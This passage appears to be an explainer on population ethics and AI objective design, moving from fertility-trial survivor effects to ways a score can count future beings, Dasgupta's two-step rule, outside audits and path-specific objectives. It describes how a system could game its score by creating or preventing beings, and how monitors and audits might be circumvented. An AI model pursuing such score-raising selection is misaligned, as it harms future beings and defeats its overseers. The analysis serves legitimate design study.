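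Nobody can list the members of such a group, because each patient receives only one treatment and researchers see only one of D₁ and D₀. For example, a woman who had a baby on gonadotropin might or might not have had one on letrozole.

Researchers therefore have to make assumptions. Chiu and colleagues first assume that every woman who would give birth on letrozole would also give birth on gonadotropin. All 56 letrozole mothers then belong to the group, along with roughly 58% of the 97 gonadotropin mothers, though no one can tell which ones. Chiu and colleagues also assume that the letrozole mothers would have had a higher average risk of complications on gonadotropin than the women who actually gave birth on it. Under both assumptions, letrozole raises the risk within the group by at most 0.9 points (−14 to 17).

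Chiu and colleagues think the first assumption is probably false, because some women may respond only to letrozole. A method with different assumptions gives an estimate that letrozole multiplies the risk by 0.98, with a confidence interval from 0.48 to 1.9, so letrozole could halve the risk or nearly double it.

### Where the likeness to necessitarianism ends

Necessitarianism is also limited to what all the options have in common, because it counts only people who will exist whichever option is chosen. Adding an option can shrink both the set of people it counts and the group of women compared in a trial. AMIGOS had a third drug, clomiphene. If researchers compared all three drugs, a woman who would have a baby on either letrozole or gonadotropin but not on clomiphene would drop out of the group.

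But some women in the group would have a child whichever drug they took. The drugs act before conception, so on Parfit's account of who gets born, such a woman would probably have a different child depending on the drug. A necessitarian list would include her but usually neither of her possible children.

The formula therefore compares outcomes for a woman's "baby", who may be a different child on each drug. If she would have a healthy baby on letrozole and a different baby, with jaundice, on gonadotropin, the formula counts letrozole as better for her "baby", although neither child is better off. Caspar Hare reasoned in the same way about Wilma's child, "whoever that turns out to be". The result agrees with a wide person-affecting view, which favours creating the child with the better life. It doesn't help decide whether the additional births on gonadotropin are good, because the group leaves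 out women who would have a baby only on that drug.

If treatment starts during pregnancy, the outcomes with and without it are more likely to belong to the same child than if it starts before conception. *Causal Effects of Prenatal Drug Exposure on Birth Defects* (2020) points out that a birth defect exists before a pregnancy ends, whether in a live birth, a miscarriage or a stillbirth. Researchers can therefore define the drug's effect on defects for every group of pregnancies, but that study had enough data to estimate it only for pregnancies that would end in a live birth with or without the drug.

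In trials where some patients die, the same person is compared under both options, but the always-survivors are a smaller group than the people a necessitarian would count. A patient who would live only if treated exists under both options and has the most at stake, yet the survivor effect leaves that patient out, whereas S would count the death as 0.

### The dispute over embryo culture media

A trial published in 2016 by researchers in Maastricht and elsewhere compared G5 and HTF, two fluids in which laboratories grow embryos for in vitro fertilisation (IVF). The review *Embryo Culture Media Influence on Live Birth Rate and Birthweight after IVF/ICSI* reports that the G5 babies were on average 158 grams lighter than the HTF babies, and that the live birth rate was slightly, but not significantly, higher with G5.

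Birthweight can't be averaged per woman, because a woman without a baby has no birthweight to enter, and entering 0 grams would be absurd. Comparing only the babies can also mislead, because if the fluids affect conception or miscarriage differently, the two sets of mothers may differ in other ways, such as smoking, as Wilkinson, Huang and colleagues (2021) point out in *The implications of outcome truncation in reproductive medicine RCTs*. G5 might have lowered the average birthweight by slowing the babies' growth, or it might have done so without harming any baby, by enabling additional births of babies who were always going to be small.

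Statisticians disagree about whether to use simple comparisons among people who have babies or special causal methods. Snowden, Reavis and Odden (2020) favour the simple comparison in *Conceiving of questions before delivering analyses*, while Chiu and colleagues favour causal methods. Defenders of the simple comparison object to the assumptions behind those methods. Wilkinson and Stocking reply that the simple comparison makes assumptions too, since it seems to require participants who are representative of the people who will use the treatment. They leave the dispute unresolved.

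Snowden, Bovbjerg and colleagues (2018), in *The Curse of the Perinatal Epidemiologist*, urged researchers to choose questions that matter to the people affected, and not to concentrate mainly on removing bias. Young and Stensrud (2021), in *Identified Versus Interesting Causal Effects in Fertility Trials and Other Settings*, contrasted the effects that data can identify with the effects of interest. For example, a randomised trial can estimate the total effect in AMIGOS without special assumptions, but few couples want fewer complications if that means fewer babies. *A generalized theory of separable effects in competing event settings* describes an opposite case, in which a blood pressure drug may seem to cause kidney injury partly because it prevents fatal heart disease, leaving more people alive to have kidney trouble.

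### How large is the bias?

Wilkinson and colleagues simulated trials of 100 to 1,000 participants, running each set of conditions 10,000 times. They included a hidden characteristic that made women less likely to have a baby and made their babies lighter. They compared birthweights only among the babies born and checked how far the result was from the true effect.

The error was usually small. Even when one treatment multiplied the odds of a birth by five, far more than is realistic, the error was no more than 0.02 standard deviations, or about 12 grams. With a much stronger hidden characteristic and a realistic effect on births, the error stayed below 0.05 standard deviations, or 29 grams. Both errors are far smaller than 158 grams, and the researchers conclude that their results support the finding that the choice of fluid can affect birthweight.

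The error became substantial when the hidden characteristic was strong and also changed how well the treatment worked. In that case, trials of 1,000 people produced almost twice as many false positives as they should have. The researchers acknowledge that an earlier study found larger problems, apparently because it assumed stronger hidden characteristics, and that the ones they assumed may have been too weak.

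For yes-or-no outcomes such as miscarriage, simulated trials of 100 or 200 people often had no cases in one group, which made the estimates badly biased or impossible to calculate. Estimates from trials of 500 or more were much better. AMIGOS was large enough by that standard, but gonadotropin roughly doubled the odds of a birth compared with letrozole, and Wilkinson and colleagues consider an odds ratio above 1.2 exceptional. Even when the simulated treatment doubled the odds, the bias was modest, provided that the hidden characteristic did not change how well the treatment worked.

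Evidence from other studies of culture fluids is mixed. Of the six studies in the review, two found lighter babies with G5, one found heavier babies and three found no difference. *Effects of different embryo culture media on birthweight following assisted reproductive technology*, a study of births at one centre, found that babies from both G5 and HTF were heavier for their age and sex than babies from a third fluid. It is also unclear which weight is healthier. In *IVF culture media affect the outcomes of embryos and babies*, CME30's account of the Maastricht trial, the researchers suggest that the G5 babies may have been normal and the HTF babies too heavy.

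### The method in 2026

Recent work has clarified the problem, but strong assumptions are still needed. Gonçalves and colleagues show that a treatment with no effect on any always-survivor can still appear to affect quality of life when researchers compare all survivors, because the survivors in the two groups are different kinds of people. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, warn that a comparison among survivors need not measure an effect in any fixed population.

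Restricting the comparison to always-survivors avoids that error, but the group changes over time. Barnatchez, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Survivor Principal Strata Over Time*, point out that the people who would survive one year on either treatment differ as a group from those who would survive three. A series of yearly effects may therefore describe increasingly unusual people. The researchers propose publishing each effect with a measure of how far the group differs from everyone who enrolled, for example in average age.

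Estimating that difference requires fewer assumptions than estimating the effect itself, but it still assumes that the treatment never causes the death of someone who would have survived without it. Barnatchez and colleagues show how to test how much the results change if that assumption is not quite true. They also note continuing doubts about whether survivor effects are useful in clinical trials.

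### Why trials report several measures

Fertility researchers have not settled on a single measure. A review that Wilkinson and Stocking cite found that IVF trials used 361 numerators and 87 denominators, in 815 combinations. Some of that variety is a problem because researchers can pick whichever result looks best. Wilkinson and Stocking advise naming one main outcome in advance, usually live birth.

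But some questions need at least two measures. If a clinic says that genetic testing of embryos spares women miscarriages, Wilkinson and Stocking would want a trial to show both fewer miscarriages per woman and a live birth rate that is not materially lower. Otherwise the testing could reduce miscarriages simply because fewer women become pregnant.

Chiu and colleagues recommend giving couples three figures for each treatment, so that they can apply their own values: the chance of a live birth, of a live birth without complications and of a live birth with them. If no baby counts as 0 and a healthy baby as 1, letrozole comes out ahead on the AMIGOS figures only for a couple who would rate a baby with complications below about −2.2. Few would rate a baby with jaundice or a longer hospital stay that low. The child's interests enter this calculation only through the parents' values, much as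 later beings affect Hibbard's formula only through the ratings of people already on the list.

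## Can the score count later beings without rewarding selection?

A score that counts later beings must depend on them, so a system may be able to raise its score by deciding who they are. Suppose that every outcome gets a single number and that each cohort member's well-being is the same across outcomes.

1. If the number never varies with later beings, the score is indifferent to them, as S is.
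2. If it does vary, some pair of outcomes differs only in its later beings, and one of the two scores higher. A system that can bring about either one can raise its score without making any member better off.

A score that counts how well later beings live must also count whether they exist, as Cara's case shows. If Cara at 8 scores higher than Cara at 2, a world without her cannot have the same score as both. The system then gains by creating her at 8 or by preventing her life at 2.

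Some of these gains are welcome, since nearly everyone wants a system to avoid creating miserable beings. A designer therefore has to decide which incentives to accept, or else drop one of the argument's assumptions by giving up the single number or limiting the system's power over who exists.

### Bobby and the easily pleased newcomer

A score that counts later beings will usually rank creating Bobby at 100 above creating Amy at 1, and most people would want it to. But suppose a service can create either a being who is hard to please and would reach level 1, or one who is easy to please and would reach 100, and will then look after whichever it creates. By the same arithmetic, the score will usually favor creating the one who is easy to please, which is the choice Hibbard fixed the cohort to prevent.

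If a score of 100 records only what a being reports, the system can build beings that report 100. If the score measures how well a life really goes, creating Bobby does bring about a much better life, but even an accurate score depends on what well-being is. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, a mind that wants only for a lamp to stay lit could really be at 100. Anyone who thinks a good life needs joy, knowledge, achievement and loving relationships, which Thornley mentions among the things future lives could contain, would score that mind much lower. A designer therefore needs a theory of what makes a life go well to tell Bobby from the lamp-watcher.

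It also matters whether anyone loses out. If a school turns Amy away to admit Bobby, she goes without a place, but if neither of them exists yet, there is nobody to turn away. When a score covers everyone who ever lives, served or not, a service can't raise it merely by turning people away, but can still raise it by creating someone happy.

Replacing people who already exist is worse than choosing whom to create. *Repugnance and replacement* describes a future with the 8 billion humans alive now and a trillion later humans, all at a well-being level of 1,000. In the alternative, the 8 billion die early, at level 10, the trillion are never born, and 11 trillion artificial minds live at level 10,000. The alternative has about 109 times as much total well-being. A rule against killing would protect the 8 billion, but a system could still arrange for artificial minds to exist instead of the trillion.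 The essay asks why we should care whether future people are human or artificial, given that people today should already make some sacrifices for future generations, whoever they turn out to be.

### Five scores compared

The table shows what happens to each score when a service adds ten beings to the ten-person example without affecting the original ten, whose levels total 52.

| Score | Ten at 9 | Ten at 1 | Ten at −9 | Incentive it creates |
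|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cohort | 0 | 0 | 0 | create anyone useful to members, however miserable |
| Total well-being | +90 | +10 | −90 | create as many lives above 0 as possible |
| Total above a critical level of 2 | +70 | −10 | −110 | create lives above 2 and prevent lives below it |
| Cohort total plus later suffering | 0 | 0 | −90 | prevent any birth that might turn out badly |
| Average well-being | 5.2 to 7.1 | 5.2 to 3.1 | 5.2 to −1.9 | create above-average lives and prevent the rest |

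The simplest fix is to score total well-being, which counts every later being and rises when the service makes any of them better off. But 53 beings at level 1 would then outscore the ten members, whose well-being totals 52. Replace, in which the members die and ten beings at 9 take their place, would also score higher, with a total of 90.

A *critical level* is meant to stop a score from rewarding large numbers of poor lives. Each new being adds their level minus the critical level, which is 2 here. Broome (1996), in *The Welfare Economics of Population*, argues that no critical level works. If a newcomer would be above it, the score implies that creating them is worth some sacrifice by existing people, which the intuition of neutrality denies. If the critical level is raised until only superb lives exceed it, modestly good lives lower the score, and existing people would have to make sacrifices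 to prevent them.

A positive critical level also leads to what Greaves calls the *Sadistic Conclusion*, that adding miserable people is sometimes better than adding people whose lives are worth living. In the ten-person example, adding twelve beings at level 1 lowers the score by 12, while adding one being at −9 lowers it by only 11. Scoring by the average leads to the same conclusion, since adding one being at −9 lowers the average to about 3.9, while adding ten beings at level 1 lowers it to 3.1.

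Broome suspects that economists like the average because it seems to express the aim of making people as well off as possible without valuing large numbers of people. But when economists use the average to measure whole societies, they bring in the selection incentive.

Adding only later suffering to the score doesn't reward creating happy beings, but it also means that a million good lives can't make up for one bad one. Pummer (2024), in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, suggests a way to keep the asymmetry without that result. On this view, the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in it can justify creating it but never require us to. A single number cannot represent this difference, because happiness that offsets suffering in a sum also raises the sum when there is no suffering to offset. A designer would need one test for which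 options are allowed and another for choosing among them.

Other formulas have problems too. Greaves describes *variable value* theories, which multiply average well-being by a factor that grows with population size but levels off. They act like totals in small populations and like averages in large ones, so a system's incentives would change as the population grew. Several theorems show that no ranking of outcomes can satisfy certain short lists of attractive conditions, such as avoiding both the Sadistic Conclusion and the Repugnant Conclusion (which Adler accepts). Greaves adds that similar theorems apply to rules about what we ought to choose, so a designer can't avoid them by refusing to rank outcomes.

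### Scoring places instead of people

A designer could list present people by name and add numbered places for later beings, scoring each place by the level of whoever fills it. Suppose exactly a thousand people will live later whatever the system does. If they would live at level 8 under Conservation and level 3 under Depletion, Conservation scores higher, even though the two policies lead to different people. Creating one more person would not raise the score, because the list has only a thousand places for later beings.

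Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Person-Affecting Paretian Egalitarianism with Variable Population Size*, give a formal method for comparing outcomes with different population sizes. They write each outcome as a list of wellbeing levels, which can be reordered before the lists are compared. For example, (3, 1) is better than (1, 2) because reordering the second list gives (2, 1), which is lower in the first place and equal in the second. A person who doesn't exist is represented by a blank, which can also be moved. Tungodden and Vallentyne treat a blank as exactly as good for a person as existing at level 0.

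Under this method, creating Bobby is better than creating Amy, but whether anyone has a complaint no longer matters. Tungodden and Vallentyne show the conflict with two options for three possible people, (blank, 3, 1) and (2, 2, blank). The second is more equal, and neither is better than the other once levels can be swapped between people. Under a theory that favors equality in such cases, the first option is unjust. Yet the first option wrongs nobody, because the second and third people have the best lives open to them and the first person doesn't exist.

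A harder problem is deciding how many places there are. *Repugnance and replacement* suggests taking the average level of the people whose existence depends on the choice and multiplying it by the smallest number of such people in any option. If that smallest number is ten, ten newcomers at 9 add 90 and twenty at 5 add 50, so the score does not reward creating more beings. But if the system could also create nobody, the smallest number is zero, newcomers count for nothing, and the score again permits creating the ten beings at −9. The method works best when something outside the system's control fixes the number of births, but even then the system can raise its score by filling the places with whoever is easiest to make happy.

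### Dasgupta's two steps

Dasgupta's theory chooses in two steps instead of giving each outcome a single number. First, the chooser groups the options by who exists in them and keeps only the option with the highest total in each group. Then the people who exist now choose among the remaining options, using weights that favour themselves.

If outsiders have zero weight, this two-step procedure handles Cara's case well. The first step eliminates creating her at 2 because creating her at 8 is better, and the second step leaves a tie between creating her at 8 and not creating her. If creating her at 8 isn't an option, creating her at 2 becomes acceptable. Broome thinks intuition supports exactly these answers.

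The first step can fail when different people might be born. Suppose the parents in Broome's example could have either of two second children, Finn or Gina. If they have no second child, their only child will be at 5. If they have Finn, both children will be at 4. If they have Gina, the first child will be at 6 and Gina at 1. Because Finn and Gina are different people, the two options fall into different groups and neither eliminates the other. In the second step, the parents look only at the first child's level, so they choose Gina. Equal sharing ruled out neglect in the earlier version only because both options involved the same second child. A system using this rule could therefore gain by creating someone it has no way of treating well.

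Grouping options by the number of people, regardless of who they are, removes this loophole. Finn's option then eliminates Gina's, by 8 to 7, and the parents have no second child. But Broome points out that the theory then loses its rationale. Dasgupta gives a population's own members extra weight because they form a community with special claims on one another, and belonging to populations of the same size doesn't make people a community. Broome also doubts that an unconceived child is like an outsider with a weaker claim, since the child has no interest in being born.

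Grouping by number is fragile too. *Repugnance and replacement* uses three worlds devised by the philosopher Michael Huemer:

- **A** has a million people at level 100.
- **A+** has the same million at 101 and another 99 million at 1.
- **Z** has the same 100 million people as A+, all at 3.

The first step eliminates A+ because Z has the same number of people and a higher total. The original million then prefer A. But if Z contains one extra person, the first step no longer eliminates A+, and the million choose A+ to gain one unit each.

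The essay suggests that the first step should instead remove any option that another option beats on every ranking in a chosen set of reasonable ones. For example, the set could contain one ranking for each critical level from 0 to 9. Adding ten beings at −9 lowers the score at every one of these levels, so doing nothing eliminates that option, even if the beings' work benefits the members slightly. Having ten beings at 9 eliminates having the same ten at 1, and Bobby eliminates Amy. Adding ten beings at 9 gains 90 at a critical level of 0 and nothing at 9, so neither that option nor doing nothing eliminates the other. The second step then picks whichever is better for the members. This method avoids more of the bad incentives than any score in the table.

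This approach still leaves an incentive to have fewer people later. Suppose the members' total is 52 under Conservation and 53 under Depletion. If there are a thousand later people either way, at level 8 under Conservation and level 3 under Depletion, the first step eliminates Depletion. But if Depletion leads to only a hundred later people, Conservation is ahead by 7,699 at a critical level of 0 and behind by 401 at a critical level of 9, so Depletion survives the first step. The members then choose it for a gain of a tenth of a unit each. They would also choose to be the last generation for an equally small gain.

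A system that controls its own options can exploit either version of the rule. It could first destroy the resources needed to treat a newcomer fairly, so that no fair option remains to rule out the unfair one. Broome raises a related puzzle about parents who can decide how they will treat a child before conceiving it. They surely ought to choose equal treatment, but the ranking that gives their existing family extra weight favors unequal treatment. Broome concludes that it is unclear what such a ranking means. Dasgupta later developed a different theory, *Generation-Relative Utilitarianism*. According to the review *Partha Dasgupta. Time and the Generations*, the decision-maker in this theory chooses as a potential parent would.

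### Relying on members' concern for others

A designer could leave later beings out of the formula and rely on the people in the cohort to care about them, as Hibbard's ratings and coherent extrapolated volition do. If this works well, the designer doesn't have to choose a population axiology in advance. Thoughtful members could welcome Bobby, refuse the lamp-watcher and forbid the beings at −9 without anyone writing a rule that fits all three cases.

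Hubinger worries that this leads to "tyrannies of the present", in which living people adopt policies that are radically unjust to future people, or even to people who might have existed. One person who replied in the same discussion accepts rule by the present to the extent that people would endorse it on reflection, and expects it to be mild because people also value letting others change and grow. Whether it is mild depends on what people would endorse, and later beings have no remedy if people endorse treating them badly.

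In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the independent researcher Adrià Moret compares a system that consults only humans to a hypothetical AI company's plan to extrapolate only its chief executive's wishes, or only men's. The executive might care about everyone after enough reflection, but few people would accept the plan on that basis. Moret argues that animals and digital minds would have more reason to worry than the people excluded by that plan, since humans have caused immense suffering to farmed animals for the pleasure of eating them.

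Digital minds may be especially at risk of suffering. Moret suggests that they would be easy to copy, that a suffering population of them could continue without anyone intervening, and that it may be hard to tell whether they suffer at all. A system might create sentient subprograms because they were useful, or simulate animals and people for research.

Moret's alternative would extrapolate the wishes of every being with a non-negligible chance of sentience. At each moment, the system would act on the wishes of the beings that already exist, and newcomers would be included automatically once they existed. If it also counted the beings expected to exist after it acts, it could create vast numbers of minds with simple wishes and satisfy those. Existing beings would know that any mind they create will get a say, so Moret expects them to avoid creating minds with worthless, easily met wishes.

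This protects later beings better than admission by consensus, since nobody can exclude a mind that already exists. If members started something that caused enormous suffering, the victims' wishes would soon count against it. But the protection starts only after the victims exist, and minds that lived and died between two updates would never get a say. A majority could also create many new minds who happened to agree with it. These minds need not be easy to please, and the majority might sincerely value their wishes.

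Critics may also object that the extrapolated wishes of predators and squirrels could be dangerous or bizarre. Moret replies that the possible victims would be included too, and that their desire to avoid extreme suffering would count heavily. Moret is less sure that anyone should try to implement the proposal. A system designed to value digital minds might create many of them and fail to detect their suffering, and a programming error could make it pursue the opposite of what everyone wanted. Pushing to include animals and digital minds might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

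### The fixed cohort as an audit

S could also stay unchanged and serve as a check on a system with a different goal. Suppose a system maximises total well-being, but may choose only options on which S is at least as high as it would be if the system did nothing. Replace fails this check because S falls to 0, although the total alone would allow it. Creating ten beings at −9 to work for the members passes the check because S rises to 5.3, but the system would not choose it because another option has a higher total.

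The combination still permits a good deal of neglect. Help and Add both pass the check, but Add has the higher total (142 versus 56), so the system creates ten newcomers and leaves the two worst-off members at level 2. And if doing nothing would mean Depletion, Conservation fails the check because it would lower S from 5.3 to 5.2.

Allowing small falls in S would permit Conservation, but somebody would have to decide how much members may lose for the sake of later beings. Tungodden and Vallentyne disagree about this. Both consider a choice between four people at level 9 and the same four at level 1 plus a fifth person at 1. Vallentyne thinks it unjust to impose such a loss on people who will exist either way. Tungodden is inclined to reject a general rule against imposing losses on such people, because it would also forbid lowering one person from 100 to 99 so that four others could live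 at 99.

A looser arrangement avoids the question by keeping S out of the system's goal. Independent evaluators measure how the cohort is faring and report to people who can change or stop the system. If the system's decisions never depend on S, it has no reason to manipulate S, and the people reading the report can decide for themselves how much weight to give later beings.

That independence is hard to keep up. If managers keep the systems that score well on S and replace the rest, they are running something like the outer training loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where the outer loop selected for behaviour that each learner's own rewards did not encourage. The audit also comes after the fact. It may reveal neglect of a service's members in time, but it can't undo the creation of a million miserable beings, and S would not count them anyway.

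### Limiting the power to create

If a system can't affect who exists, it can't raise its score that way, so the score can safely count later beings. A designer might therefore forbid the system to create sentient beings or influence births. A ban on creating digital minds wouldn't make a hospital scheduling program any less useful.

Influence over births is much harder to remove, since most policies change who is born. Broome gives the example of a tax system, which affects how easily couples can find a home and therefore when they have children. Banning a finished system from creating minds also doesn't cover the minds its developers may create while building it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* argues that even if later versions of Emma receive enough pleasure to make up for their suffering, the earlier versions will already have suffered irreparable harm, and that market pressures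 probably wouldn't allow such compensation.

A more precise limit would remove the system's incentive to influence who exists, without trying to remove the influence. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a method for parts of the world that they call *delicate*, meaning that it is hard to say what would be good there and easy to do harm on purpose. Their examples include users' preferences and political beliefs. The designer chooses a default action and predicts what would happen to the delicate part under it. The system then evaluates every other action as if the delicate part were still going to follow that default course. If a is the action, d is the default and Z(d) is what happens to the delicate part under the default, the system maximises

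U(a, Z(d))

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a system trained this way has no incentive to control the delicate part, because changing it cannot raise the score.

They do not apply the method to populations, but a designer could treat who exists as delicate. Let U be total well-being and doing nothing be the default. Add then scores 52, the same as no change, because the calculation leaves the newcomers out. Creating ten beings at −9 to work for the members also scores 52, because without those beings the members get no benefit from their work. If ten children will be born by default, improving their lives still raises the score.

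If Conservation is the default, the method sensibly ranks Depletion lower. It assumes that the thousand people who would live under Conservation live in the depleted world at level 3, although they would never live there. Depletion then scores 3,053 and Conservation scores 8,052.

The method gives the system no credit for changing who exists, so it does not satisfy someone who wants the system to choose Bobby over Amy. If ten miserable beings will exist by default, the system gains by helping them but not by preventing their creation. The result also depends on the designer's choice of default. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single time step, experiments cannot identify the effects the method needs, so the designer has to trust a causal model.

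The system may also change the delicate part as a side effect of pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm, and they say that proving stability is an open problem. Almost any policy changes which people will exist in the future, and this may do no harm in itself. Creating suffering minds would be harmful, but if a system's calculations produced such minds as a by-product, the score would be the same as if they had produced none, and the system would have no reason to calculate in another way.
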